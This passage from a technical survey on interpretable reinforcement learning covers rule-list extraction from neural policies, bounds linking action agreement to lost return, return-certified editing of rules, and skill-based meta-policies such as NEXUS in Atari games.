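| VIPER tree, coordinates | 0 | 0.505 | 0 |

The lists had a median of nine rules, and the coordinate trees had more than 350 leaves. The coordinate trees failed completely on grids of other sizes, because a test such as "the agent's column is at least 5" means something different there. The trees with relational features transferred about as well as the lists, so the vocabulary made the difference, not the use of logic. The original network also transferred, so the rules preserved an ability it already had.

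Much of that ability is in `path_to` and `go_towards`, which the program implements as a single hand-written predicate that runs a breadth-first search, a standard way to find the shortest path, and returns the next move. When the program turns left towards the key, "this is the next step on the shortest path" correctly explains the program's move, but nothing in the experiment shows that the network searches for paths. The lists agreed with the networks in about 91% of states on the 8-by-8 grid, compared with almost 99% for the relational trees. Garrido-Merchán argues that fidelity is the wrong measure for this task, because the lists transfer just as well. That is reasonable if the program is going to replace the network, but if the network stays in control, the list misstates the network's action in about one state in eleven.

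### Balancing a pole with thresholds

CartPole is a standard task in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The task has no objects to relate to each other, so the vocabulary consists of tests such as "the angle is at least 0.02". The resolution $B$ determines how many intervals the method divides each number's range into.

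With $B=2$, the lists had about nine rules and agreed with the network in about 90% of states, but scored only about 210, compared with 489.8 for the network. Small errors add up when the pole has to stay up for hundreds of steps. With $B=3$, the lists had about 34 rules and scored 473.3, and with $B=12$, they had about 120 rules and scored 479.6.

On CartPole, the lists scored lower than decision trees in all fifteen runs. Averaged over six resolutions, they scored 78.5 points less than CART trees and 76.2 less than VIPER trees. A PPO network has no action values, so this version of VIPER weights each state by the gap between the network's two highest action scores. The highest possible score in CartPole is 500, so the lists can't have been more than about 20 points behind at $B=12$, and most of the average difference must come from coarser resolutions. On Acrobot, where the agent swings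 up a two-part arm, the trees scored about 15 points higher.

Garrido-Merchán attributes the losses to the form of the list. A tree can use one test for many of its leaves, whereas a list has to repeat the test in each rule. But every tree has an equivalent rule list, so the form alone makes a list longer without making it worse. The limit of three conditions per rule and the greedy search may matter more. The choice of thresholds doesn't seem to be the cause, because using the thresholds that a tree would choose made the CartPole lists worse on average.

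### Why threshold rules multiply

A sensible policy for CartPole might push right when the pole's angle plus some multiple of its angular velocity is large enough. On a graph of angle against angular velocity, the boundary between pushing left and pushing right is then a slanted line. Threshold tests on single quantities produce only horizontal and vertical boundaries, so they have to approximate the slanted line with a staircase.

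Suppose both inputs run from 0 to 1 and the network pushes right when $x+y\geq 1$. With $B=10$, the thresholds divide the square into 100 cells. The line $x+y=1$ cuts ten of them in half, and the rules are wrong in half of each because they give a single action per cell. If all inputs are equally likely, the rules disagree with the network in 10 × ½ × 1/100, or 5%, of cases. With $B=20$, the line cuts 20 cells and the disagreement is 2.5%, so halving the error takes twice as many steps in the staircase.

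With three inputs, the boundary is a surface that cuts through a cube, and the number of cells it crosses grows with $B^2$. With $d$ inputs, it grows with $B^{d-1}$:

| Inputs | Order of cells cut at $B=10$ | Increase when $B$ doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 times |
| 3 | 100 | 4 times |
| 4 (CartPole) | 1,000 | 8 times |
| 8 (LunarLander) | 10,000,000 | 128 times |

Garrido-Merchán proves this growth for flat, slanted boundaries and evenly distributed inputs. A numerical check gave exponents of 1.000, 2.011 and 2.909 for two, three and four inputs, close to the predicted 1, 2 and 3.

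The result counts the cells that the rules have to distinguish, but one rule can cover many cells, so actual lists are much shorter. As $B$ went from 2 to 12 on CartPole, the number of rules grew about 13-fold, while $B^3$ grows 216-fold. In LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task, the lists grew from about 20 rules to about 300. The lists stayed fairly short partly because they got much of the boundary wrong. Even the longest agreed with the network in only about 78% of states and scored 155, against the network's 221.

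Adding the predicate `tipping_right`, defined as $x+y\geq 1$, to the vocabulary avoids the problem, because one rule and a default then reproduce the policy exactly. But someone has to think of that predicate first, as someone had to write the path search for DoorKey.

### States and facts that extraction leaves out

LunarLander also shows that agreement on the teacher's own states can be a poor guide to a student's performance. Students trained only on those states crashed at every resolution, with returns between −467 and −240, even as their agreement with the teacher on held-out states improved. With DAgger, the return rose to the 155 mentioned above. A student that will replace the network needs to be faithful in the states it reaches itself, while rules that explain a network still in control need to cover the states the network reaches, including unusual ones that may be missing from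 the records. In the game with the two defenders, the adversary almost stopped moving up and down late in training, and the activation rates for those moves fell to zero. The network can still choose those moves in unfamiliar situations, but rules extracted from late recordings would give little idea of when.

More recordings don't help if the vocabulary lacks a fact that the network uses. The effect of missing facts can be estimated before extracting any rules, by grouping the recorded states that have identical facts and counting the most common action in each group. If the driver brakes in 70 of 100 such states and keeps its speed in the other 30, deterministic rules over those facts can match at most 70 of the 100 actions. Adding these counts across all groups and dividing by the number of recorded states gives the highest fidelity that the vocabulary allows on those records. If the extracted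 rules come close to this ceiling, they need new predicates to improve much further. If they fall far short, the problem is the search or the penalties. The estimate is useful only if many states share the same facts, since a vocabulary that gives every state its own description always has a ceiling of 100%.

A high ceiling doesn't prove that the network uses the facts in the vocabulary. Suppose a Pong network relies on the position of the opponent's paddle, as Delfosse and colleagues' SCoBots did, but the vocabulary used to extract rules includes only the ball and not the opponent. Because the opponent's paddle follows the ball closely, rules about the ball would have almost perfect fidelity in ordinary games but give the wrong reason for the network's actions.

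## How much return the rules can lose

An extracted rule list that picks the same action as the network in most states can still earn much less return when it runs in the network's place. The coarsest list for CartPole agreed with its network in about 90% of states but earned less than half the return. An exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns shows how much a disagreement can reduce the return.

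### From disagreements to lost return

In each state $s$, the student imitates the network's highest-ranked action, $a_T(s)$. In the formulas below, the teacher $T$ is therefore the policy that always takes this action, even if the network normally samples its actions. $S$ is the student, and $J$ is the expected return from the start of an episode.

Let the teacher control the agent for the first $k$ steps and the student from then on. With $k=0$, this earns the student's return, and as $k$ grows, it approaches the teacher's. Raising $k$ by one hands a single additional decision to the teacher, which changes the expected return by $\gamma^k$ times the advantage of the teacher's action, measured with the student's values. Adding up these changes and grouping them by state gives the performance-difference identity:

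$$J(T)-J(S)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_T(s)\,\mathrm{Adv}_S(s,a_T(s)),\qquad d_T(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t}\gamma^t\Pr(s_t=s).$$

The identity comes from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). The weight $d_T(s)$ is the share of time the teacher spends in state $s$, with later steps counting for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the first step of an episode has a weight of 0.01 and the hundredth has 0.0037. An ordinary fidelity score counts all recorded states equally, so it can differ from one that uses these weights.

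Wherever the two policies agree, the teacher's action is also the student's, and its advantage is zero. Only the disagreements contribute. Let $\varepsilon$ be their total weight and $R_{\max}$ the largest size of a reward. Every value lies between $-R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so no advantage can exceed $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Garrido-Merchán uses this to bound the lost return:

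$$J(T)-J(S)\le\frac{2R_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

### What 99% agreement guarantees

With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is $2\times0.01/0.0001=200$. Returns in such a task lie between −100 and 100, so no two policies can differ in return by more than 200 anyway. The bound guarantees a loss of at most 1 only if the student disagrees in at most one of every 20,000 weighted visits.

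The bound is useless here, but no bound that uses only the disagreement rate can be better. A task with a start state and two rooms shows why. Going left gives a reward of 1 and leads to a room that gives 1 at every step forever. Going right leads to the other room, and all the rewards are −1 instead. The teacher goes left and the student goes right, but they agree everywhere else. The first step has a weight of 0.01, so the student agrees with the teacher in 99% of weighted visits, yet the teacher's return is 100 and the student's is −100.

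A similar result holds for episodes with a fixed number of steps. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell give a worst-case loss of $T^2\varepsilon$ for an episode of $T$ steps with costs between 0 and 1. The loss grows with $T^2$ because there are $T$ chances to make a mistake and each mistake can add cost at up to $T$ steps.

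Better training can sometimes avoid this squared growth. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that a student trained on recordings can avoid it by learning to give the teacher's actions high probability and using the same policy at every step. The paper's main results also assume that the student's class of policies contains the teacher, which is seldom true of short rule lists over a fixed vocabulary. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the remaining error misspecification error, and neither a better algorithm nor more computation removes it. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions no algorithm avoids the squared growth, even if it can query the teacher during training.

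### Whose states to count

The identity also works with the roles reversed. It then uses the states that the student visits and the teacher's values:

$$J(T)-J(S)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s d_S(s)\,\big[V_T(s)-Q_T(s,\pi_S(s))\big].$$

The term in brackets is the return lost through one wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Suppose this loss is never more than $u$, and the student disagrees with the teacher in a weighted share $\varepsilon_S$ of its own visits. The total loss is then at most $u\varepsilon_S/(1-\gamma)$. If making and undoing a wrong turn in a maze lowers the return by 0.02, 1% disagreement lowers it by at most 0.02 in total. This bound is the theoretical reason for DAgger, which records the action the teacher would choose in states the student reaches. The bound doesn't help in the task with two rooms, because the teacher can't undo the first step and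 $u$ is 200.

Even on the student's own states, more agreement with the teacher can go with a lower return. Bastani and colleagues constructed a task with episodes of $T$ steps, in which the teacher earns $T$. A policy that always goes left disagrees with the teacher in a share of steps that shrinks like $1/T$, but it earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees in a fixed share of steps, but it earns $T-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is less than 1. In long episodes, choosing between the two by fidelity would therefore select the policy that earns nothing.

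### Weighing each disagreement

The worst-case bound charges every disagreement as if it were the fatal step in the task with two rooms. If the actual advantages are known, there is no need for this. Let $D$ be the set of states where the policies disagree. Garrido-Merchán's advantage-gap certificate is

$$|J(T)-J(S)|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s\in D}d_T(s)\,\big|\mathrm{Adv}_S(s,a_T(s))\big|.$$

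Suppose an agent starts at a fork, where the teacher takes a short route worth 0.90 and the student takes a longer one worth 0.85. They agree on every later step. The fork again has a weight of 0.01, so $\varepsilon$ is 1%, and the advantage of the teacher's action is 0.05. The certificate gives $0.01\times0.05/0.01=0.05$, which is exactly the return the student loses. The agreement rate is the same as in the task with two rooms, where the loss was 4,000 times as large.

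A positive advantage in the identity means the student would have done better to copy the teacher, and a negative one means the student's own choice was better. The certificate does not account for these signs, so it overestimates the difference when some disagreements help and others hurt. A one-sided version keeps only the positive terms and bounds the loss alone.

### A test with 16,944 states

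Garrido-Merchán checked both bounds on a small grid with two rooms and a locked door between them. The agent has to fetch a key in the left room, open the door and reach a goal in the right room. Each step subtracts 0.01 from the reward, reaching the goal adds 1, and $\gamma$ is 0.99. The positions of the agent, key, door and goal vary, which gives 16,944 reachable states.

A program that knows the transition probabilities can calculate the student's values by solving one linear equation per state:

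$$V_S(s)=R(s,\pi_S(s))+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,\pi_S(s))\,V_S(s').$$

A second set of equations gives the teacher's visits, and neither calculation involves sampling. The experiment used fifteen networks trained until they solved the task and fifteen whose training stopped early. "Edited" lists went through the editing stage described below. The figures are averages over the middle half of the runs.

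| Student | Weighted disagreement | Worst-case bound | Certificate | Actual difference | Certificate below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules from fully trained networks | 5.0% | 994 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 15 of 15 |
| Rules from half-trained networks | 29.2% | 5,780 | 0.739 | 0.366 | 13 of 15 |
| The same rules after editing | 31.5% | 6,240 | 0.573 | 0.573 | 15 of 15 |

Returns in this task range from −1, for an agent that never arrives, to about 0.81, so a bound on lost return is uninformative if it exceeds 1.81. The worst-case averages are far above that. For the fully trained networks, the certificate was informative in all fifteen runs, and the median ratio of the worst-case bound to the certificate was about 13,700.

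That ratio mostly measures how bad the worst-case bound is. The 0.073 in the first row is a gain. In all fifteen runs, none of the teacher's actions had a positive advantage where the policies disagreed. The rules therefore did better than the network's top-ranked actions, and the one-sided bound on the loss is zero. With half-trained networks, some disagreements raised the return and others lowered it, and the certificate was twice the actual difference.

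Computing the certificate requires the student's values and the teacher's visits, which are enough to calculate both returns and the difference between them directly. The certificate is therefore most useful for breaking that difference down by state, to show which disagreements lost the most return.

### Edits that must raise the return

Once a program can calculate returns exactly, it can try to improve the rules. Garrido-Merchán's editing stage, called expansion, proposes adding a more specific rule at some position in the list, reordering the rules or deleting one. It then calculates the new list's return and keeps the change only if the return rises by at least a fixed margin $\tau$.

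This guarantees that the list never gets worse and that the process ends. Returns differ by at most $2R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so the number of accepted edits can't exceed that range divided by the margin $\tau$. With $R_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\tau=0.01$, the limit is 20,000. In the experiment, two edits were enough for every list to achieve a higher return than its network.

The lists from fully trained networks were already optimal with six rules, and the editing stage changed nothing. The lists from half-trained networks had an average return of 0.603 before editing. Editing raised fourteen of the fifteen to the optimum of 0.8122 and the other to 0.8108. All fifteen then beat their networks, by about 0.10 on average.

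That margin compares the lists with networks that sample their actions. The margin was about 0.57 against the same networks when they always took their top-ranked action. A half-trained network can rank the wrong action highest in some state and still succeed by occasionally sampling another. The rules imitate the top-ranked actions, so they copy the weaker version of the network. Anyone claiming that rules match or beat their teacher should therefore state which version of the network they used for comparison.

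The process isn't guaranteed to find the best possible list, because it tests one edit at a time. Suppose an agent following the list neither picks up the key nor opens the door. Fixing one fault leaves the agent stuck at the other, so neither fix raises the return and the process rejects both. The breakdown by state is also misleading here. It attributes the whole loss to the failure to open the door and none to the failure to pick up the key, because an agent with the key would still get stuck at the door.

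The test also doesn't remove rules that never fire, because deleting one leaves the return unchanged and so can't clear the margin. One of the published lists ends with two rules that have no conditions, `move(up)` and then `move(right)`. The second can never determine an action, but it is still in the list.

The guarantee doesn't depend on who proposes the edits. Garrido-Merchán gave three of the weak lists to the language model Claude, which found that the rule for walking to the key didn't apply next to the door, so an agent standing there without the key was stuck. Claude wrote four edits, and the return test accepted all of them. The returns rose from 0.50, 0.50 and 0.34 to the optimum. The automatic search had reached the same result after evaluating 65, 98 and 57 candidates. Three lists are a small sample, but they suggest that an informed proposer can greatly shorten the search, while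 the test still protects against bad edits.

### When the return can only be estimated

All of this assumes a finite set of states that a program can list, known transition probabilities and rewards, and exact evaluation. Robots and Atari games rarely meet these conditions. States collected by DAgger can replace the complete list, and test episodes can replace exact evaluation, but the average return over those episodes may be too high or too low.

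A simulator still allows a fair comparison. One can run the old and the new rules from the same starting conditions and subtract the returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error, puts the true gain above

$$\text{average gain}-2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$ after $n$ independent pairs. To confirm that an edit helps at $\delta=0.05$, an observed gain of 0.05 needs about 2,400 pairs, and a gain of 0.005 needs about 240,000. The exact test could accept either from a single calculation.

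Small samples can leave a promising change unconfirmed. In a LunarLander comparison in *SGM* (2025), the average gain was positive, but the plotted lower bounds stayed below zero at every sample size up to the maximum of 19 pairs.

High-confidence policy improvement follows the same principle. It accepts a candidate policy only if a lower bound on its performance, calculated from data not used in training, exceeds a set threshold, and otherwise keeps the old policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) used a test of this kind in simulations with more than 2,000 repetitions and returned a policy worse than the old one at most 5% of the time.

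An editing process makes many such tests, and the errors add up. If 98 candidates are all useless and each has a 5% chance of passing, about five will pass. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) allows an error probability of $\delta/2$ in the first round, $\delta/4$ in the second and so on, so the total never exceeds $\delta$. Candidates in the same round share its allowance. Because the allowance shrinks each round, later rounds need more data to accept the same gain.

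Repeated testing causes another problem if the agent has several goals, such as speed and few collisions. *TAME* (2026) points out that losses can accumulate when each new policy is compared only with the one before it. Comparing each new policy with the original would reveal these losses.

Sometimes nobody can run the new rules at all, and the only evidence is a log of what the old policy did. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) states the usual aim for this case:

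$$\Pr\big(J(\text{new})\ge J(\text{old})-\zeta\big)>1-\delta.$$

Here, $\zeta$ is a loss that people are willing to tolerate. One standard method departs from the old policy only in states where the log contains enough data. This is sensible, but it rules out many of the repairs that made the edited lists better than their networks, because those repairs can change actions in states the network seldom visited, and a log of its behaviour contains little data on those states.

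### Equal returns and equal reasons

Higher fidelity can come with lower return. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a simple model for Ms. Pac-Man that agreed with its network in 82.9% of cases but played badly. For RoadRunner, a decision tree agreed with its network in only 54.7% of cases but scored slightly higher than the network. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), a tree for LunarLander earned a return of 233, above its teacher's 149, while a tree for a simulated running robot earned 5,023, below its teacher's 8,898.

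A tree that earns more return than its teacher may be a good replacement for it and still explain it poorly. The RoadRunner tree is wrong about its teacher almost half the time. A similar return wouldn't show that a tree explains its teacher correctly either. Two routes to a goal can be equally long, and one agent may prefer a route because it avoids an enemy while another prefers the same route because it passes a key.

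Even rules that match an agent's every action don't establish why the agent chose those actions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2025) found policies that visited the same states and took the same actions in the original task but differed in how much each input mattered. Combining such policies gave agents that coped better with changed conditions than the individual policies did, so the policies must have reacted differently to some unfamiliar states.

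Editing deliberately widens the gap between the rules and the network. In the key-and-door task, disagreement with the half-trained networks' top-ranked actions rose from 29.2% to 31.5%, while the return improved. The edited rules explain what the agent does if they control it, but if the network stays in control, they may hide a fault that the original rules exposed. For example, the unedited lists left an agent without the key stuck beside the door. That fault may have come from the network or from the extraction, so someone investigating the network would want to test it in that position, but after Claude's edit the rules no longer give any reason to do so.

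## Skills chosen by readable rules or code

The longest rule lists that Garrido-Merchán extracted for LunarLander had about 300 rules, and each rule could only choose an engine for a single moment. Better predicates alone don't solve this problem. Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, reprint NUDGE's policy for Seaquest, the submarine game. In simplified notation, two of its rules are:

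```
fire_left :- visible(enemy), same_depth(enemy), right_of(enemy), facing(left)
aim_left  :- visible(enemy), same_depth(enemy), right_of(enemy), facing(right)
```

In both rules, the submarine is to the right of an enemy at the same depth. It fires if it faces the enemy and turns around if it doesn't. Other rules cover enemies on the left, enemies above and below, missiles, and divers in each of four directions. The full list has 16 rules with 46 conditions, and each rule chooses only one joystick move. A reader has to work out from many moves whether the submarine is chasing a diver or dodging a shark.

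Rules can be shorter when they choose skills instead of individual moves. For example, a rule can choose "rescue the diver" and leave the steering to a separate policy. The rule is then easier to read, but it no longer explains why the agent steers as it does.

### What a skill consists of

Sutton, Precup and Singh gave the standard definition of a skill in 1999, under the name "option". A skill is a triple $(I,\pi,\beta)$, where $I$ is the set of states in which the skill may start, $\pi$ is the sub-policy that chooses the moves, and $\beta(s)$ is the probability that the skill ends on reaching state $s$. On the slippery key-and-door grid, `go_to(key)` may start whenever the agent isn't holding the key, and it ends when the agent faces the key. If the agent has to cover three squares straight ahead and slips on one step in five, the skill takes 3.75 steps on average, and one line in the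 rule list covers all of them.

The meta-policy, which decides which skill is active, can learn values for skills much as an ordinary agent learns values for actions. If skill $o$ starts in state $s$ and runs for $k$ steps, its value is

$$Q(s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}r_{k-1}+\gamma^k V(s_k)\right].$$

A skill's end condition is easy to overlook when reading a rule. Suppose `go_to(key)` ended on any square next to the key, whichever way the agent faced. If the agent was not facing the key, the rule `pick_up :- facing(key)` would not apply, so the agent would start `go_to(key)` again, which would end at once. The agent would stay beside the key forever, even though both rules look sensible.

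An agent can also discover skills by itself during training, but these skills have no names. Emunds and colleagues note that they often overlap, or that one skill ends up doing everything. The systems below therefore start from skills that people or language models have named.

### Plans and reward machines

SDRL, the 2019 system of Lyu and colleagues, uses a symbolic planner to put the skills in order. People describe each skill by what must be true before it and what will be true after it. For the key-and-door grid, the descriptions could be:

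```
get_key:    needs not holding(key)               gives holding(key)
open_door:  needs holding(key)                   gives open(door)
reach_goal: needs open(door)                     gives at(goal)
```

The planner finds that the agent has to get the key, open the door and go to the goal, in that order. A neural network learns to carry out each step, with a reward for completing it. The system tracks how well each step has been learned, so the planner can avoid steps that keep failing.

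In a simple rule list, the rule `go_to(key) :- not holding(key)` explains the agent's choice by the present state. A plan also gives the purpose, which is that the agent needs the key to open the door. But this explanation depends on the plan's descriptions of what each skill does. If the trained `open_door` skill fails half the time, the plan still lists an open door as its result. SCALAR, a 2026 system that Emunds and colleagues describe, has a language model write such descriptions and then corrects them using recordings of what the skills did.

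A reward machine describes the task itself as a small automaton. It consists of a set of internal states $U$ with a start state $u_0$ and some end states, a set of symbols such as "red" and "triangle", and two functions. At each step, the machine receives the set $\omega$ of symbols that are currently true. One function, $\delta_u(u,\omega)$, gives the machine's next state, and the other, $\delta_r(u,\omega)$, gives the reward. In an example from Li and colleagues, the agent has to reach a red triangle, then any green object, then a blue object that isn't a triangle. One possible route goes like this:

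| The agent reaches | Machine state before | Machine state after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A green circle | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | 0 |
| A red triangle | $u_0$ | $u_1$ | 0 |
| The same green circle | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | 0 |
| A blue triangle | $u_2$ | $u_2$ | 0 |
| A blue circle | $u_2$ | end | 1 |

The agent must visit the green circle after reaching the red triangle, and an earlier visit does not help. The grid looks the same on both visits, so the policy takes the machine's state as a second input, $\pi(a\mid s,u)$. This state can also be used to explain the agent's behavior. For example, the agent heads for something green because it has already reached the red triangle.

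However, the machine only defines what earns reward, and a trained policy may pursue that badly or not at all. In state $u_1$, the agent's task is to find something green, but if it just wanders about, "it is looking for something green" misdescribes its behaviour. The machine also depends on a grounding for its symbols, which can be faulty.

### A network for each skill

Emunds and colleagues' NEXUS system uses a short program, the meta-policy, to choose among neural skills. At every step, the system receives a list of objects with their positions, the meta-policy picks a skill, and that skill picks the joystick move. In Seaquest, the three skills are `fight_enemies`, `rescue_divers` and `surface`.

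Each skill $n$ has its own reward function and its own network $Q_n$, which estimates how much of that reward each move will bring. All the networks learn from the same play, whichever skill was in control. If the submarine shoots a shark, the fighting network learns from a reward of 1 and the rescue network learns from the same step with a reward of 0. The training target for skill $n$ at time $t$ is

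$$G_{n,t}=r_{n,t}+\gamma\left[\lambda\,G_{n,t+1}+(1-\lambda)\max_{a}Q_n(s_{t+1},a)\right].$$

$\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the target relies on the rewards that followed rather than on the network's own estimate. The last term assumes that skill $n$ will also choose the next move. In play, the meta-policy chooses again at every step and may switch to another skill, so each skill learns partly as if it would not be interrupted.

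Because of this constant re-selection, a NEXUS skill has no end condition of its own and stops when the meta-policy picks something else. In Seaquest, "low oxygen" means a reading below 10, so the low-oxygen condition for surfacing stops holding once the reading returns to 10. If a game let the player leave the surface at that point, the submarine could dive again with an almost empty tank.

Emunds and colleagues compare three meta-policies for choosing skills. The neural one uses a network to estimate the expected game score for each skill and picks the skill with the highest estimate. The symbolic one is a fixed program. The mixed one uses rules to decide which skills are allowed and a network to choose among them.

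### Two moments in Seaquest

As a rule list, the symbolic program for Seaquest is:

```
1. surface        :- oxygen_low or all_divers_collected
2. fight_enemies  :- enemy_close
3. rescue_divers  :- diver_available
4. otherwise fight_enemies
```

The mixed version's rules have no order. `fight_enemies` is always allowed, `rescue_divers` is allowed if a diver is available, and `surface` is allowed if oxygen is low or all the divers are on board. An enemy counts as close if it is less than 40 pixels away.

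Suppose that at two different moments the submarine has three divers on board and a fourth is in view. At the first moment, the oxygen reading is 8 and a shark is 30 pixels away. At the second, the reading is 50 and the shark is 90 pixels away.

| | First moment | Second moment |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen low | yes | no |
| All divers collected | no | no |
| Enemy close | yes | no |
| Diver available | yes | yes |
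| Symbolic version picks | surface | rescue_divers |
| Mixed version allows | all three skills | fight_enemies, rescue_divers |

In the first moment, low oxygen alone makes the symbolic version surface. In the second, the full reason has four parts because rule 3 applies only when rules 1 and 2 don't: there is a diver, oxygen isn't low, the divers aren't all on board, and no enemy is close.

The mixed version's rules allow every skill in the first moment, so the reason for the submarine's next move lies in the network's value estimates. Emunds and colleagues report that the mixed agent spent about 20% of all steps rescuing divers, which was 30% of the steps in which rescue was allowed. Rescue was therefore allowed in about two thirds of all steps, and since fighting is always allowed, the network had a choice in at least that many. When Emunds and colleagues replaced the network's choices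 with random picks among the allowed skills, the agent did worse in both Seaquest and Kangaroo, and the loss was larger in Seaquest.

### What the rule counts compare

Emunds and colleagues measure readability by counting rules, conditions, and the average number of conditions someone has to check to follow one decision.

| Seaquest policy | Rules | Conditions | Checks per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
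| NUDGE | 16 | 46 | 23.56 |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 4 | 4 | 3.00 |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2 | 3 | 2.50 |

For the symbolic version, the four possible outcomes take 1, 3, 4 and 4 checks, an average of 3. This average counts every outcome equally, however often it occurs in play.

The counts for NEXUS cover only the meta-policy. NUDGE's rules also determine how the submarine fights and how it reaches a diver, which NEXUS leaves to neural networks. Sorting NUDGE's 16 rules by purpose shows how much of the difference this accounts for:

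| Purpose of the rules | Rules | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Surfacing for air or with all divers | 2 | 2 |
| Firing | 2 | 8 |
| Aiming | 4 | 12 |
| Dodging enemies and missiles | 4 | 12 |
| Reaching a diver | 4 | 12 |

Both systems use the same two conditions for surfacing. The other 14 rules, which contain 44 of the 46 conditions, mostly concern how to fight or how to reach something. NEXUS uses two networks for this instead. The policy as a whole isn't eight times simpler, because most of it has moved into these networks, which aren't included in the count.

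Separately, the figure for NUDGE makes the comparison too favorable to it. The figure is based on a reader going down the list and stopping at the first rule that applies, but NUDGE evaluates all its rules at once and combines their weighted values. A complete account of one decision therefore involves all 46 conditions and 16 weights.

The mixed version has the lowest count of all, although its rules often leave the final choice to a network. Its count is low because it has fewer conditions and the measure doesn't include the network. Emunds and colleagues describe the mixed version as trading interpretability for flexibility.

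A fairer comparison would use the same question for both methods. NEXUS can explain why the agent is rescuing a diver with at most four conditions, which NUDGE can't do directly, but only NUDGE can explain why the agent just moved left. The comparison could also include rules extracted from each NEXUS skill, with the same fidelity required for every skill, and add them to the count. Emunds and colleagues did not test the policies on readers and leave a user study to later work.

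### Scores, and a drop the rules don't predict

The main experiments gave every agent the object list directly, so they leave out errors in reading the screen. In a separate test, Emunds and colleagues made 10% of detections fail and added random errors to the object data. In Seaquest, agents that met this noise only after training did much worse, but NEXUS agents trained with it lost little. PQN, the main baseline, is a simplified deep Q-network that trains on many copies of a game at once. NEXUS is built on it. Besides the usual score, Emunds and colleagues measured progress towards the goals in the games' manuals, which are to collect divers in Seaquest and to climb to the child in Kangaroo. They also tested the trained agents in versions of both games without enemies or other threats. These are averages, over six training runs for NEXUS and the PPO and PQN baselines:

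| Agent | Divers, normal game | Divers, no threats | Kangaroo level completed, normal game | Kangaroo level completed, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.7 | 4.7 | 33% | 33% |
| PQN | 4.8 | 4.0 | 47% | 41% |
| NEXUS, neural | 9.2 | 6.7 | 71% | 59% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 12.4 | 41.0 | 84% | 52% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 10.8 | 15.3 | 86% | 72% |
| NUDGE | 4.1 | 7.3 | 110% | 102% |
| BlendRL | 15.8 | 55.6 | 102% | 118% |

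(Values above 100% presumably include platforms in the next level.)

All three NEXUS versions got further towards the manuals' goals than the plain networks. In the normal Seaquest game they also scored higher, about 2,100 to 2,200 points against 1,361 for PQN. In Kangaroo, the neural version averaged the most points of the three (1,889) but completed less of the level than the other two. Its results also varied greatly between runs.

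BlendRL did better than NEXUS on every measure of goals in the table, and NUDGE did better in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute much of this to the hand-written logic in those two systems about when to fire and where to move. They are probably right, but NEXUS also uses a good deal of hand-written knowledge. GPT-4o, a language model, drafted the skills, rewards and rules from the game manuals, and people then changed many of them. For Seaquest, they dropped one of the four skills, rewrote the rewards, set the distance and oxygen thresholds, and reordered the rules. They derived all the rules for the mixed version by hand.

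Using a separate network for each skill appears to matter. Emunds and colleagues also trained a single PQN network on the skill rewards. In one version, the symbolic program chose which reward counted at each step, much as a reward machine does. The single network performed much worse than NEXUS in both games because it learned one or two of the behaviours and failed to coordinate them.

The third test environment, Crafter, is a Minecraft-style survival game. The NEXUS agents learned all five skills the language model had proposed, including gathering resources, fighting and finding food, while PQN concentrated on some of them. When the game no longer required drinking, the NEXUS agents did as well as before or better.

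Emunds and colleagues attribute such results to the rules, which switch off a skill when the game no longer requires it. The Seaquest results fit this explanation. Without enemies, the symbolic version stopped interrupting rescues to fight, and it collected over three times as many divers. The mixed version improved much less, perhaps because its network could still choose to fight when no enemies were present.

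Kangaroo doesn't fit this pattern. Without monkeys and falling objects, the symbolic version's rule for handling threats can't apply, so the agent uses its climbing and fruit-collecting skills during that time instead. Someone reading the rules would expect it to climb higher, but the share of the level it completed fell from 84% to 52%. This drop is far larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 3 and 9 percentage points, although Emunds and colleagues call the Kangaroo drops small.

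The rules are identical in both versions of the game, so they alone can't explain the drop. The climbing network may never have learned what to do in places where a monkey used to interrupt it, or it may have used the monkeys as landmarks. The agent may also have spent more time on fruit. Running the climbing skill alone in both versions would help distinguish between these possibilities.

### Does a skill do what its name promises?

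NEXUS can truthfully report which skill is active and which reward trained it. How the skill chooses its moves remains unexplained, and Emunds and colleagues limit their claims accordingly. A reader, however, sees only the skill's name, and the name can differ from the reward. These are the final rewards for Seaquest:

| Skill | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| `rescue_divers` | The count of collected divers goes up |
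| `fight_enemies` | +1 when the score rises, −1 when the player loses a life |
| `surface` | +0.1 when the oxygen supply refills |

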